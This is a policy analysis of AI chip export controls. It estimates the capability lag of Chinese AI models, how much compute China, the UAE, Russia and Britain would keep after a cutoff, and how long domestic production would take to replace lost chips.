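DeepSeek-V3 came out 21 months after GPT-4 and beat it with less than a sixth of the computation, an efficiency gain of at least 2.8 times a year. DeepSeek has since reported an even faster gain. By the rule of thumb, V4.1-Flash took about 4.3 × 10²⁴ operations (6 × 16 billion × 45 trillion), less than half of V4-Pro's total. The company says the newer model matched V4-Pro before post-training and did 5% to 10% better on held-out tests. DeepSeek made these measurements itself, and it attributes part of the gain to better training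 data.

In the table, Moonshot appears to have matched Grok 4 with about a ninetieth of the computation, but this overstates its efficiency, because Epoch AI calls its Grok 4 estimate speculative and the Kimi figure may leave out reinforcement learning. Even among American models, though, the size of a single training run only loosely predicts the score. GPT-5 outscored Grok 4 with about an eighth of the computation.

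After a cutoff, a state could still train models faster as methods become more efficient. If efficiency improves 2.8-fold each year, a training run that takes 167 days now would take about a week in three years, on the same chips and for the same result. These gains don't help the state catch up, because a rival with more chips can use the same methods. Finding new methods also takes chips for experiments, so a state short of chips would depend more on what others publish.

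Chinese developers have said that a lack of chips holds them back. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that his company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, never money. He guessed that Chinese laboratories needed about four times as much computation as the best foreign ones to get the same result. In January 2026 Justin Lin, who led Alibaba's Qwen models, told a conference in Beijing that OpenAI could put huge amounts of computing into next-generation research, while his own team spent most of its resources on serving customers. He put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders within three to five years below 20%. Both men would benefit from looser export rules, but such remarks also risk putting off investors and recruits, so they seem fairly credible.

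### The measured lag

The usual way to measure the lag is to find the most recent American model that a new Chinese model can match. Several bodies did this in 2026, using different tests. Epoch AI compared the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, with the best closed ones. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested V4-Pro in cyber operations, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a model that the Beijing company Z.ai released in June. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), covers only hacking skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a newer result for hacking, based on Z.ai's GLM-5.3.

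| Measured by | Models and tests | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, in *DeepSeek-V4* | V4-Pro, reasoning | 3 to 6 |
| Epoch AI | Best open models, January to May 2026 | 4 |
| CAISI | V4-Pro, five fields | 8 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, all fields | 6 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, cyber | 4 |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2, cyber | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3, cyber | 6 to 7 |
| Epoch AI | Chinese models since 2023, average | 7 |

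Epoch AI's four-month lag comes from a lenient test, which counts an open model as level with an older closed one unless the closed model is significantly better. If the open model has to score strictly higher, the lag is six months. The average gap in scores was 8 points, or nearly seven months of progress at the frontier's pace of 14 points a year in Epoch AI's data.

The choice of tests matters even more. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, V4-Pro looked about two months behind. CAISI fixed its list of tests before it saw any results, and two of them used problems that were not public. On one of those two, in which a model rewrites a program in another language, V4-Pro scored 44% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On three mathematics contests V4-Pro scored 96% or 97%, which left little room for a gap to show. *How far behind are open models?*, an online analysis, likewise finds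 that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also warns that testers may run open models through outside hosts whose bugs lower the scores. Such bugs explain little of CAISI's result, because CAISI ran V4-Pro on its own cloud servers and first reproduced one of the developer's scores.

A lag of a few months can mean a large difference in ability. OpenAI and DeepSeek released GPT-5.5 and V4-Pro a day apart, and CAISI's scores imply that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 14 times V4-Pro's. Caixin Global (2026) reports that Stanford's AI Index put the best American and Chinese models only 2.7% apart. These results may be compatible, because a small percentage difference in an average score can correspond to a large difference on hard tasks.

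Hacking shows this most clearly. UK AISI found that the lag on its tests, which was 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, had narrowed. But two closed models of April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then made unusually large jumps. In July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compared Moonshot's newest model, Kimi K3, with the strongest American ones. The testers gave each model 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. The American models ran code of their choice in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, against 28.5 for the American models, though it finished the whole attack once in ten attempts.

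### Why a small lag doesn't show that chips matter little

All these measurements come from a time when Chinese developers could still use foreign chips, both at home and in rented data centres. The measured lag therefore reflects restricted access, and a full cutoff could produce a much larger lag.

Followers also save computing power because others have already tried approaches that failed. Once OpenAI showed in September 2024 that long reasoning makes a model much better, other laboratories knew the approach was worth pursuing. DeepSeek published its own reasoning model, R1, four months later. Its V4 models use an optimiser (the procedure that adjusts a model's weights in training) that other researchers developed openly, and V4.1-Flash adapts a published design for processing long prompts with less computation. Losing access to imported chips would leave most of this learning intact,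 though it might weaken because the leading American companies publish much less about their methods than they once did.

A more disputed channel is distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. This saves the follower much of the work of finding good solutions. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. If an exchange averaged 2,000 tokens, that would be about 32 billion tokens, or 0.1% of what DeepSeek used to pretrain V4-Pro. But copied answers are far more useful per token than ordinary web text, and developers use them mainly in post-training, which uses less data. Nobody outside these companies knows how much the copying improved their models.

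The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 did so badly at writing exploits. A plausible reason is that American companies block many hacking requests in the public versions of their models, which would leave few good answers to copy. The evidence is mixed, because CAISI found GLM-5.2 closer to the frontier in hacking than overall, the opposite of what this explanation predicts.

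Rivals that cut off a state's chips can also try to stop it from collecting their models' outputs, by checking customers' identities and closing suspicious accounts. This is harder than closing an account at a data centre, because a few thousand ordinary-looking accounts can collect a lot of text, and resellers in other countries can hide the real customer. The state would probably keep some access to those outputs after losing the chips.

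### Does computing power decide, or does ingenuity compensate?

IFP argues that computing power is decisive. With more chips, a country can train larger models, test more new designs, support more well-funded laboratories and let its models reason for longer. If AI systems do more of the work of AI research, inference chips will speed up that research too. CFR thinks the gap may already be widening for this reason. IFP estimated that, without exports or smuggling, the United States would get 21 to 49 times as much of the computing power made in 2026 as China. IFP wants the United States to keep its lead in chips, but its argument that more chips allow more experiments fits what Liang and Lin have said.

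*The End of the Foundation Model Era* argues that DeepSeek showed American companies never technically needed to spend so much on training. It says the techniques DeepSeek used were public and American laboratories knew them, but their investors rewarded spending. DW, the German broadcaster, makes the milder claim that Chinese companies faced with chip controls concentrated on open models built on "good enough" technology, and moved from years behind to a few months behind.

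The efficiency gains are real, but American companies also economise on computation, which is hard to reconcile with the claim about incentives. OpenAI, for example, seems to have trained GPT-5 with much less computation than xAI used for a weaker model. And if the techniques are public, a company with more chips can apply them at a larger scale.

One way to compare the two readings is to ask how long ago the United States had as much computing power as China has now. By Epoch AI's figures, the United States had 72% of the world's 20 million H100e at the end of 2025, or 14.4 million. If that total had been growing 2.6-fold a year, it passed 2.8 million, China's total including rented chips, about 21 months earlier. The measured lag of about seven months is a third of that, so Chinese developers must have made up much of the difference in other ways. The lag doesn't show how much came from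 their own ideas and how much from copying.

Without the rented chips, China's 1.86 million H100e would match the American total of about 26 months earlier. If China then added 1.1 million domestic H100e a year and no chips broke, it would have about 5.2 million at the end of 2028, roughly the American total of late 2024, so its lag in computing power would be about 49 months. If the lag in capability stayed at a third of the lag in computing power, it would be about 16 months. At the recent pace of progress, that would be a gap of 19 points on Epoch AI's index, compared with 8 points in early 2026.

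The 16-month figure is a rough guess because the one-third ratio comes from a single moment. If ingenuity and copying can fully compensate, the lag could stay near seven months. A state would be 43 months behind if its models didn't improve at all for three years, but this is very unlikely given how much it could still learn from published work. The lag could also grow faster than an estimate based on the ratio if American laboratories get much more out of using AI to do research.

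The American rule on rented chips could show how far a state would fall behind, provided that Washington enforces it from February 2027 and doesn't license the existing rentals. If computing power is the deciding factor, Chinese models should start to fall further behind on non-public tests during 2027 and 2028, after developers have used up the benefits of the training they did abroad. If ingenuity makes up for the lack of chips, the lag should stay between four and eight months even as the difference in chips grows. Public benchmarks would be a poor guide, because developers tune their models to them.

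According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier of its index since 2023 has been American. A laboratory can stay close behind by copying, but a Chinese model that led on a broad set of new, private tests would be strong evidence that a laboratory does not need the most chips. If Chinese models fell behind on tasks for which American companies withhold their models' answers, but kept up elsewhere, copying would probably explain more of the small lag than ingenuity does. A sudden tightening of access to American models would test this more directly, but if it came at the same time as a chip cutoff, it would be very hard to tell which had caused a wider lag.

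## What would a state without its own chip industry keep?

A state that imports all its accelerators has no domestic production to offset an embargo. Often a foreign company owns and runs the chips on its soil, so the state doesn't control them. The AI capability it would keep after a cutoff therefore depends on who controls the chips as well as how many there are.

### Whose chips, and who runs them

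Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu ask in *人工智能计算主权* how much AI computing is on a state's territory, which country's companies own the data centres, and which country's companies designed the chips. Their census covers nine large public cloud providers, which together have about 70% of the world market. According to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, these providers had 132 regions (groups of large, connected data centres) with AI accelerators, in 33 countries. Twenty-four of the countries had hardware good enough for training, and the other nine had only inference chips. Brazil was the only one of the 33 in South America, and South Africa was the only one in Africa.

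Voronoi's *The World's AI Compute Hubs*, an infographic on the census, notes that only the United States and China have accelerators from domestic suppliers. The other 31 host countries depend on foreign designs, nearly all of them American. Voronoi puts the American share of the world's accelerators above 95%, which is consistent with ChinaTalk's count that Chinese designs provide 904,000 of about 20 million H100e, or 4.5%. Countries outside the 33 mostly rent chips from abroad, so nearly every state except China depends on American designs.

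American companies also run most of the data centres. The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded* reports that American firms operate 87 of the 132 regions, Chinese firms 39 and European firms six. The United States has 26 of the regions and China has 22, so American firms run at least 61 of the 84 elsewhere, or 73%, and Chinese firms run at least 17.

Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, reached a similar figure by a different method. They collected public information on 775 existing and planned data-centre projects outside the United States, up to the third quarter of 2024, and used investment as a stand-in for computing power. American companies operated 18% of the projects, but these accounted for 48% of the investment. They could not identify an operator for 36% of the investment. Leaving that part out,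 the American share is 48 ÷ 64 = 75%. In 26 countries, all the investment with a known American or Chinese operator was American, and in eight, including Ghana, Zambia and Bangladesh, it was all Chinese.

Britain hosts far more AI computing capacity than it controls. The University of Oxford's *UK cannot rely on access to the world's most advanced AI* cites researchers' estimates that the country hosts about 4% of the world's capacity but has sovereign control over only about 0.1%. If every foreign operator shut its service, Britain would keep about one-fortieth of the computing power on its soil. If the 0.1% is a share of a world total near 20 million H100e, Britain would keep about 20,000 H100e.

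One of the researchers, Amro Awad, says the servers could become "unusable" because foreign companies own the control plane, the software that assigns machines to customers. He is probably right about the first weeks, but Nvidia's chips have no known off-switch, so a government could seize the servers, erase them and install open-source software. Seizure would work less well for chips that cloud companies design for themselves, such as Google's, because outsiders have less software for them. Seizing servers would also be a drastic step against an ally.

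Many governments are instead paying for their own data centres. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index of 185 government-backed projects, finds that more than three-fifths have a disclosed foreign partner, and that four-fifths of those involve an American company. Nvidia supplies the chips for 45% of the infrastructure projects. CNAS rightly concludes that building national data centres only shifts a country's exposure from one layer of American technology to another. But the shift matters a great deal in a cutoff, because nobody abroad can close an account to cut off chips that the state owns and runs.

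### The Gulf campuses

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has the largest plans. G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, is building a campus meant to reach 5 gigawatts. OpenAI and Oracle are to operate 1 gigawatt of it, called Stargate UAE, under the agreement announced in May 2025. Zanon (2026) says in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* that the full campus could use power equal to a quarter of the country's current demand.

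Much less exists so far. El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial* reported in the autumn of 2026 that the first 200 megawatts were almost finished. If a GB300 needs about 2.2 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling, then

200,000 kW ÷ 2.2 ≈ 91,000 chips, or about 227,000 H100e.

The full 5 gigawatts would hold about 5.7 million H100e at the same ratio, three times what China has at home.

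The licences are also much smaller than the plans. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain, the Saudi state's AI company, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each. At 2.5 H100e per chip, that is 87,500 H100e for each company. G42's allowance would fill about 40% of the first 200 megawatts, so the rest would need chips imported under later licences or American companies' licences. Microsoft says it has licences to bring the equivalent of 81,900 A100s into the UAE, or roughly 26,000 H100e. Humain has announced a target of 1.9 gigawatts by 2030, more than 20 times what its 35,000 chips would draw.

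The Commerce Department said the two Gulf companies had to meet strict security and reporting requirements but did not publish the terms. An earlier American rule shows what such terms can look like. *Silent Saboteurs* (Goujon, Reynolds and Larsen, 2025) describes the AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025, which the Trump administration dropped before it took effect. The framework would have limited most countries, including the UAE and Saudi Arabia, to about 50,000 H100e over three years. Companies that wanted more would have had to report regularly where their chips were and submit a plan for keeping Chinese equipment out of their data centres.

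The Decoder reports that the UAE excluded Chinese technology in exchange for access to Nvidia and Microsoft products. Accepting such terms removes a fallback, because a state that then loses its American licence has no Huawei systems running and few engineers who know them.

Withdrawing the licences would amount to an embargo. If the American operators left as well, what the UAE kept would depend on who owned the chips. If the first 200 megawatts contain G42's full 35,000 chips and American companies own the rest, the UAE would keep about 87,500 H100e without seizing anything. That would be plenty for the country's own inference. If all the chips were in one place, it would also be enough to repeat a training run of Grok 4's size in a little over six months.

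Running the chips without American help would be harder in some places than in others. CNAS lists an Abu Dhabi government cloud with more than 4,000 Blackwell chips, which Oracle operates on infrastructure provided by G42's subsidiary Core42. If Oracle left, Core42 might still have the machines but would have to replace Oracle's software. A UAE state institute trained Falcon 180B, the country's best-known early model, in 2023 on up to 4,096 A100s in Amazon's cloud. The institute published the weights, so the country would keep the model after a cutoff, but it could not repeat the training run in that cloud.

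The Gulf states could also lose chips to an attack, without any decision in Washington. Iranian drones hit Amazon's data centres in the UAE and Bahrain in 2026, according to El Colombiano. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that the UAE is replacing the single campus with smaller, hardened sites. Dispersed sites should survive an attack better, but they make it harder to use all the chips for one training run.

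### Russia after 2022

Russia has already experienced most of a cutoff. The United States imposed broad export controls after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and Nvidia stopped sales to Russia the following month. American cloud companies stopped accepting Russian customers, and TSMC stopped making processors for Russian designers. Russia cannot make its own accelerators because its factories are decades behind TSMC's.

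The Top500, a ranking of supercomputers based on results their owners submit, is the best record of what Russia had before the cutoff. The table lists the largest Russian machines in the November 2021 ranking and the largest known delivery since.

| Chips | Owner | Number | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chervonenkis, A100 | Yandex, a search company | 1,592 | 500 |
| Lyapunov, A100 | Yandex | 1,096 | 345 |
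| Galushkin, A100 | Yandex | 1,088 | 340 |
| Christofari Neo, A100 | Sberbank, the largest bank | 792 | 250 |
| Servers shipped through India in 2024 | Russian trading firms | about 8,900 | about 8,900 |

Bloomberg reported in October 2024, based on trade data, that an Indian pharmaceutical company had shipped Russia 1,111 Dell servers containing either Nvidia H100 or AMD MI300X chips between April and August that year. These servers normally hold eight chips each. The reported value of $300 million comes to about $270,000 a server, roughly the usual price at the time, so the two figures are consistent. The United States then sanctioned the company, which could prevent later shipments but not recover the servers already delivered.

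That one route brought in about six times as much computing power as the four older machines combined. This counts only detected smuggling, so Russia's true stock is larger by an unknown amount. It is still tiny by international standards. The roughly 10,000 H100e in the table are about 0.05% of the world's total at the end of 2025, and smugglers brought China more than 60 times as much in 2024 and 2025.

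Official figures are harder to use. Russia's national AI strategy, as revised in February 2024, puts the combined speed of the country's supercomputers at 0.073 exaflops in 2022 and sets a target of 1 exaflop by 2030. The seven Russian machines in the 2021 ranking add up to almost exactly the 2022 figure, so the official baseline is probably just their sum, without any private or smuggled chips. Germany's JUPITER supercomputer alone passed 1 exaflop on the same kind of test in 2025, with about 24,000 Nvidia chips.

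There is little evidence that Russia has turned to Chinese accelerators. At the end of 2024, President Putin ordered the government and Sberbank to work with China on AI research, but that order doesn't show that China supplied any chips. Nobody seems to have documented Chinese accelerators reaching Russia on the scale of the Indian shipments. Sberbank's head, German Gref, said in 2023 that graphics processors were the hardest hardware to replace. He had an interest in asking for state help, but the smuggling suggests he was right.

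Russian developers have adopted Chinese models much more visibly. Yandex said it started training its YandexGPT 5 Pro, released in early 2025, from the weights of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. T-Bank, a Russian bank, also built models on Qwen. Sberbank trains from scratch, and in November 2025 it published GigaChat 3 Ultra, which has 702 billion parameters, of which 36 billion are active for each token. The model is similar in size and general design to DeepSeek's V3, which came out about 11 months earlier, in December 2024, and has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active.

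No independent test seems to compare GigaChat with the newest open models. If it roughly matched DeepSeek's V3, it was about 13 points behind DeepSeek's V3.2 of December 2025 on Epoch AI's index, or nearly a year of progress. A Russian company can download the stronger model, so Russian users have at least the capability of foreign open-weight models, whatever Russian laboratories produce.

Russia kept training AI models after the cutoff. Sberbank and Yandex launched their first chatbots in the spring of 2023, more than a year after Nvidia left. The chips already delivered evidently kept working, as one would expect under an embargo. Russia also kept getting some chips through third countries, so its experience is weak evidence of what would happen to a state that the supplier could cut off completely.

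### What could Chinese accelerators replace?

A state that lost American chips might turn to Huawei. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, wrote in May that Chinese providers had a severe short-term shortage of domestic AI chips for export, and Huawei itself has admitted that it cannot meet demand at home. Bloomberg reported in July 2025 that Huawei had offered Ascend 910Bs to buyers in the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Thailand, but only in the low thousands.

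There are also political obstacles. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a project using 3,000 Ascend chips, and her office withdrew the statement a day later. That same month the US Commerce Department warned that using Ascend chips anywhere could break American export rules. This threat deters states that still hope to buy from Nvidia, so it has little force against one that has already lost access.

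Even with political approval, Chinese exports could not replace the largest orders. The 35,000 GB300s licensed for G42 have the arithmetic speed of about 172,000 Ascend 950s, roughly a sixth of the 950s that Epoch AI expected Huawei to make in 2026. Exporting a tenth of China's output for the year would supply about 110,000 H100e, less than the 175,000 H100e that Washington licensed for G42 and Humain together. ByteDance and DeepSeek are queuing for the same chips, so Beijing would probably reserve exports for governments it badly wanted to win over.

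Even a few thousand Chinese chips would be a large gain for a state that has almost no accelerators. Cunningham estimates that 3,000 Huawei Ascends could handle at least three-quarters of the load on DeepSeek's whole public service in February 2025. The Decoder, citing the New York Times, says Huawei is trying to fit Chinese chips into existing African data centres. A state that used Huawei's chips would then depend on the company for repairs and software.

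### Downloads, graphics cards and a friend's cloud

A state can lose access to closed models faster than it loses chips. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how the Commerce Department required Anthropic in June 2026 to get licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. Washington later lifted part of the restriction. Nobody could switch off a model in this way if its weights were already on a user's own disks.

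Many governments build on open-weight models. CNAS found that 14 of the 25 government-backed model projects that disclosed a base model used Meta's Llama. As of June 2026, another 21 projects were training smaller models from scratch, more than twice as many as at the end of 2024. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend open weights as a hedge but consider them more politically exposed than people assume. For example, a government could lose access to the next release, which is a reason to download each one as it appears.

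A state with a modest stock can also train. CNAS describes A.X K1, a Korean model that SK Telecom's consortium pretrained in about 73 days on 1,024 to 1,536 H200s. South Korea makes memory chips, but the accelerators were Nvidia's. The model has 33 billion active parameters and saw about 10 trillion tokens, so by the usual rule of thumb its pretraining took

6 × 33 billion × 10 trillion ≈ 2 × 10²⁴ operations,

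about 60% of DeepSeek-V3's total and a 250th of Grok 4's. Russia's known stock could do this, and so could the 20,000 H100e that Britain might keep. Every further model would have to share the same aging chips.

A state with no other chips could still run some models on gaming graphics cards. Nvidia's RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes of memory and about a third of an H100's speed at 8-bit arithmetic. A model with 30 billion parameters, compressed to 4 bits each, takes up 15 gigabytes, so it fits on one card. The compressed V4-Flash takes up 151 gigabytes and needs about eight. Each card reads its memory at about 1 terabyte a second, so a model that uses 16 billion parameters per token could write at most 125 tokens a second for one user, and rather fewer in practice.

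Consumer graphics cards are enough for an office or a university department. A government could collect them from shops and private owners, but ordinary computers link them too slowly for large-scale training, and the cards break more often under constant use than in a gaming machine. Their supply would be hard to stop, since resellers can hide a few hundred cards far more easily than racks of Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

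Some states would rent computing capacity from a friendly country. According to the census, Chinese providers already run at least 17 AI regions outside China, and in 2025 Huawei offered foreign customers remote use of its large Ascend systems in China. A state not under an American arms embargo might also rent capacity in Southeast Asia. If operators there drop their Chinese customers because of the November 2026 rule, they will have up to a million H100e to rent to others, though the US government could extend the rule to new customers.

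If a state rents computing power from a friendly country, that country can cut off access, and its intelligence services may be able to see what the state is doing. Tan notes that cloud computing is enough for training frontier models, intelligence analysis and most commercial uses, but that autonomous weapons and real-time battlefield decisions still need chips on site. For those, a state without its own chip industry would have to rely on chips it had bought before the cutoff.

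## When could a state absorb the loss?

A state absorbs a cutoff if it still meets a stated aim by a stated date. The claim that China could absorb the loss of its rented chips is therefore incomplete without an aim and a date. It is almost certainly true if the aim is to keep today's chatbots running next month, but probably false if the aim is to match the best American model at the end of 2028.

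For the chips themselves, one sum is enough. The stock after *t* years is

C(t) = K × (1 − f)^t + (D + S) × [1 + (1 − f) + … + (1 − f)^(t − 1)],

where K is the computing power that still works right after the cut, f is the share of chips that break each year, D is a year's domestic output and S is a year's smuggled inflow. The first part gives the survivors of the old stock. The second adds up the new chips and lets them start breaking a year after they arrive. If C(t) is at least what the aim requires on the chosen date, the state has enough chips to absorb the loss.

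### What China would keep on the day of the cut

ChinaTalk's ledger for the end of 2025 gives K for three possible cuts.

| What China loses | H100e left | Retained share |
|---|---|---|
| Rented capacity | 1,816,000 | 64% |
| Rented capacity and legal imports | 1,356,000 | 48% |
| Everything foreign | 904,000 | 32% |

Only the first row covers what the United States could cut off today. The other two would require a way to disable chips inside China, and no chip there has a known off-switch. The first row is also the least certain, because China would keep 75% under ChinaTalk's low estimate for rentals and 50% under its high one.

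Other estimates of the rented share are lower. Sigrid Wang of Hutong Research, a Chinese advisory firm, puts it at roughly 30%, according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back*. Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. shuts China's back door to Nvidia chips* cites an Institute for Progress estimate of 24%, with another 22% from smuggled chips. If China lost only the rented share, it would keep about 70% or 76%.

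A total in H100e doesn't show which kinds of chips would be lost. The rented chips are mostly recent Nvidia models, which developers used heavily for training. At home, China has about 570,000 H100e of the chips best suited to training. If all the rented chips were of that quality, losing them would leave China with 570,000 of about 1.6 million H100e, or 36% of its good training capacity. That is a much bigger loss than the 64% figure suggests.

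### How long replacement takes

Suppose China lost both its rented capacity and its legal imports, about 1.49 million H100e. How long Huawei would need to make that much again depends on which of its 2026 chips one expects it to be able to keep making:

- All 1.5 million Ascends: 880,000 H100e a year, so 1.49 million ÷ 880,000 ≈ 1.7 years, or 20 months.
- Only the chips whose memory Chinese factories could make: 379,000 + 121,000 = 500,000 a year, or 3 years.
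- Only the chips with domestic high-bandwidth memory (HBM): about 120,000 a year, or 12 years.

These times ignore breakage and the other Chinese chipmakers. The next table adds 5% breakage a year, then the other makers' output, assumed to be a quarter of Huawei's. The last column gives the replacement time for the rented chips alone, without either adjustment.

| Huawei's output a year | Rented and legal chips | With 5% breakage | With breakage and other makers | Rented chips only |
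|---|---|---|---|---|
| 880,000 H100e | 20 months | 22 months | 18 months | 14 months |
| 500,000 H100e | 3 years | 3.7 years | 2.8 years | 2.1 years |
| 120,000 H100e | 12 years | never | over 40 years | 8.5 years |

If China produces a constant 120,000 H100e a year and 5% of its stock breaks each year, the stock levels off at 2.4 million H100e, where annual breakage equals annual production. This is below the 2.84 million China started with, so the stock never returns to its starting level.

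The bottom row is useful mainly as a warning about 2026 and 2027, because nobody expects output to stay constant. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make nearly 1 million H100e a year by 2028 from Chinese HBM alone. If output rose by the same factor each year, it would be about 350,000 in 2027 and would total roughly 1.47 million from 2026 through 2028, cutting the 12 years to about three. The top row is too optimistic, since Huawei is using up its foreign memory and can't repeat the 2026 mix.

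Smuggling helps most when domestic output is low. At the 480,000 H100e that Epoch AI estimates for 2025, it would cut the 20 months to 13 and the 12 years to about two and a half. Smugglers may not be able to sustain that rate. The Straits Times reports that at least two of Nvidia's server partners have suspended deliveries to customers in Southeast Asia, the region many of the smuggled chips passed through.

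Two of the simplifications understate how long China would need to replace its imported chips. If Ascends do only 78% of their rated work, as the comparison of the 910C with the H100 suggests, replacement would take 26 months rather than 20. The 1.5 million H20s equal only about three months of Huawei's 2026 output in H100e, but 19 months of it in memory bandwidth, which matters more for inference.

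Getting back to 2.84 million H100e also doesn't undo the damage. Huawei would have made the same chips without a cut, and they would have come on top of the old stock. After two years at 880,000 a year with 5% breakage, China would have

1,356,000 × 0.9025 + 880,000 × 1.95 ≈ 2.9 million H100e,

against 4.3 million if nobody had cut anything off.

### A state that makes no chips, and one that bought a million with a switch

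For a state without a chip industry, D is zero and the sum depends almost entirely on who owns the chips. The first 200 megawatts of the campus in the United Arab Emirates amount to about 227,000 H100e. If the Abu Dhabi company G42 owns 87,500 of those and the American operators shut theirs down, the country keeps 39%. If 5% of the remaining chips break each year, it has 75,000 H100e after three years and takes more than 13 years to lose half of the 87,500.

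A state can't replace the chips it has lost unless somebody sells it more. Smuggling could at least make up for chips that break, which for the Emirates would be about 4,400 H100e in the first year. One Indian route brought Russia twice that in 2024. If the Emirates smuggled in 8,900 H100e every year, they would have about 108,000 after five years, less than half of what they had before the loss. Britain would start with far fewer, perhaps 20,000 H100e under its own control out of some 800,000 on its soil.

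If China had also bought a million H200s with a working licence check, the ledger would total 3.84 million H100e, and the United States could cut off 2.03 million of them, counting the rented chips. The retained share would fall from 64% to 47%, but China would keep the same 1.82 million H100e as if it had never bought the H200s. Huawei would need 14 months to replace the H200s at its 2026 production rate, or two years if it used only memory that Chinese factories could supply.

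A state depends more on imported chips as it buys more of them. McGuire calculates that 3 million H200s delivered in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. If those chips had an off switch and the United States used it, and also cut off China's access to rented computing power, China would keep 31% of its total computing power.

If each H200 ran on a three-month licence and the renewal dates were spread evenly, the chips would stop working gradually, with about two-thirds still working a month after renewals ended, one-third after two months and none after three.

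Losing the H200s would leave China worse off than refusing them only if buying them had led its own industry to make fewer chips. IFP thinks this unlikely, because Huawei can't meet domestic demand and Beijing uses procurement rules to keep buyers for domestic chips. A state with no chip industry has no production to displace, but if the revocable H200s were all it had, it would have no computing power left after three months.

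### Four aims

The computing power a state needs varies about thirtyfold with its aim, even excluding the frontier. The table below uses Corvino's demand figures and the chip requirements for particular uses. The waiting times assume 5% breakage and annual output between 500,000 H100e (Huawei, with memory that Chinese factories could make) and 1.1 million H100e (all Chinese makers at the 2026 rate).

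| Aim | H100e needed | If China loses rented chips | If China loses everything foreign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the services and training of spring 2026 running | 559,000 | At once | At once |
| Surveillance, military and industrial uses | 82,000 to 410,000 | At once | At once |
| Ten long answers a day for a billion people, plus the first aim | 1.1 million | At once | 2 to 5 months |
| An hour of agent work a day for a billion people, plus the first aim | 2.4 million or more | 7 to 16 months | 1.4 to 3.4 years |
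| Match the American frontier | Grows with the rivals' stock | No date in sight | No date in sight |

China could keep its existing AI services running on its own chips alone, with about 345,000 H100e to spare. Early reporting is consistent with this. Jia Zijian, who founded an education technology firm, told AFP that the new American rule had barely affected companies that build AI into their products, because few of them train models and those that do don't need the best chips (The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*). He spoke only days after the rule took effect, when most rentals could still continue, so his account is weak evidence about what happens once they stop.

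How long the home stock would be enough depends on how fast the need for inference chips grows. If that need grew fivefold a year, the stock would be enough for about 11 months, or about 15 if domestic production added 1.1 million H100e a year. If the need doubled each year, the stock and domestic production together would meet it for more than three years.

**Military and intelligence work.** A state can sustain these uses after any of the cuts in the table if it gives them priority. Even if Corvino's figure is five times too low, they would take less than half of China's own chips. Chinese military researchers seem to want Nvidia hardware. HeadTopics' *Chinese AI Firms Seek Overseas Nvidia Capacity*, a copy of a Reuters report, says that a university with deep ties to the armed forces bought H200s in October 2026 despite being on an American blacklist. But a laboratory that prefers Nvidia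 chips may not need them, and procurement records show purchases of dozens of such chips, not thousands.

The calculation doesn't show whether the models will be good enough. A thousand hacking agents need few chips, but they may face defenders whose models are a year newer. A state whose military aim depends on beating a rival with newer models is, in effect, trying to keep up with the frontier.

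**Mass use by the economy.** The Chinese government has stated this aim. BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's research institute for emerging economies, describes the State Council's AI+ programme, which is meant to bring AI into manufacturing, healthcare, transport, communications and public administration. The five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 adds robots and drones. China already has enough chips at home if mass use mostly means chatbots and document work, but it would have to wait if mass use means agents that work an hour a day for everybody.

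Four years after losing its rented chips, China would have 3.3 million H100e at the lower rate of output or 5.6 million at the higher. Either would in theory be enough to cover the agent hour, so losing the rented chips would delay this aim but not put it out of reach by 2030. This assumes that the chips run agents as efficiently as Nvidia's GB300, but a tuned GB300 ran 41 times as many agents as an untuned H200 in the same benchmark. Poor software could easily push the date back by years.

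A smaller state could find it easier to give everyone an hour of agent work a day. At the benchmark speed, G42's 35,000 GB300s could do this for about 48 million people, several times the population of the Emirates. The 20,000 H100e under British control could do it for about 11 million people, in a country of nearly 70 million, and only if all of that capacity came from GB300s.

The amount of compute needed to stay at the frontier keeps growing. Suppose Huawei replaced all the rented chips in 14 months. At the latest growth rate, the world's stock would triple in that time, from 20 million to about 61 million H100e. China would again have 2.84 million, but its share of the world's total would have fallen from 14% to 4.7%. Without the cut, and with rentals no larger than before, China would have had about 3.9 million, or 6.3%. So most of the fall comes from rivals' growth, and the cut adds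 somewhat to it.

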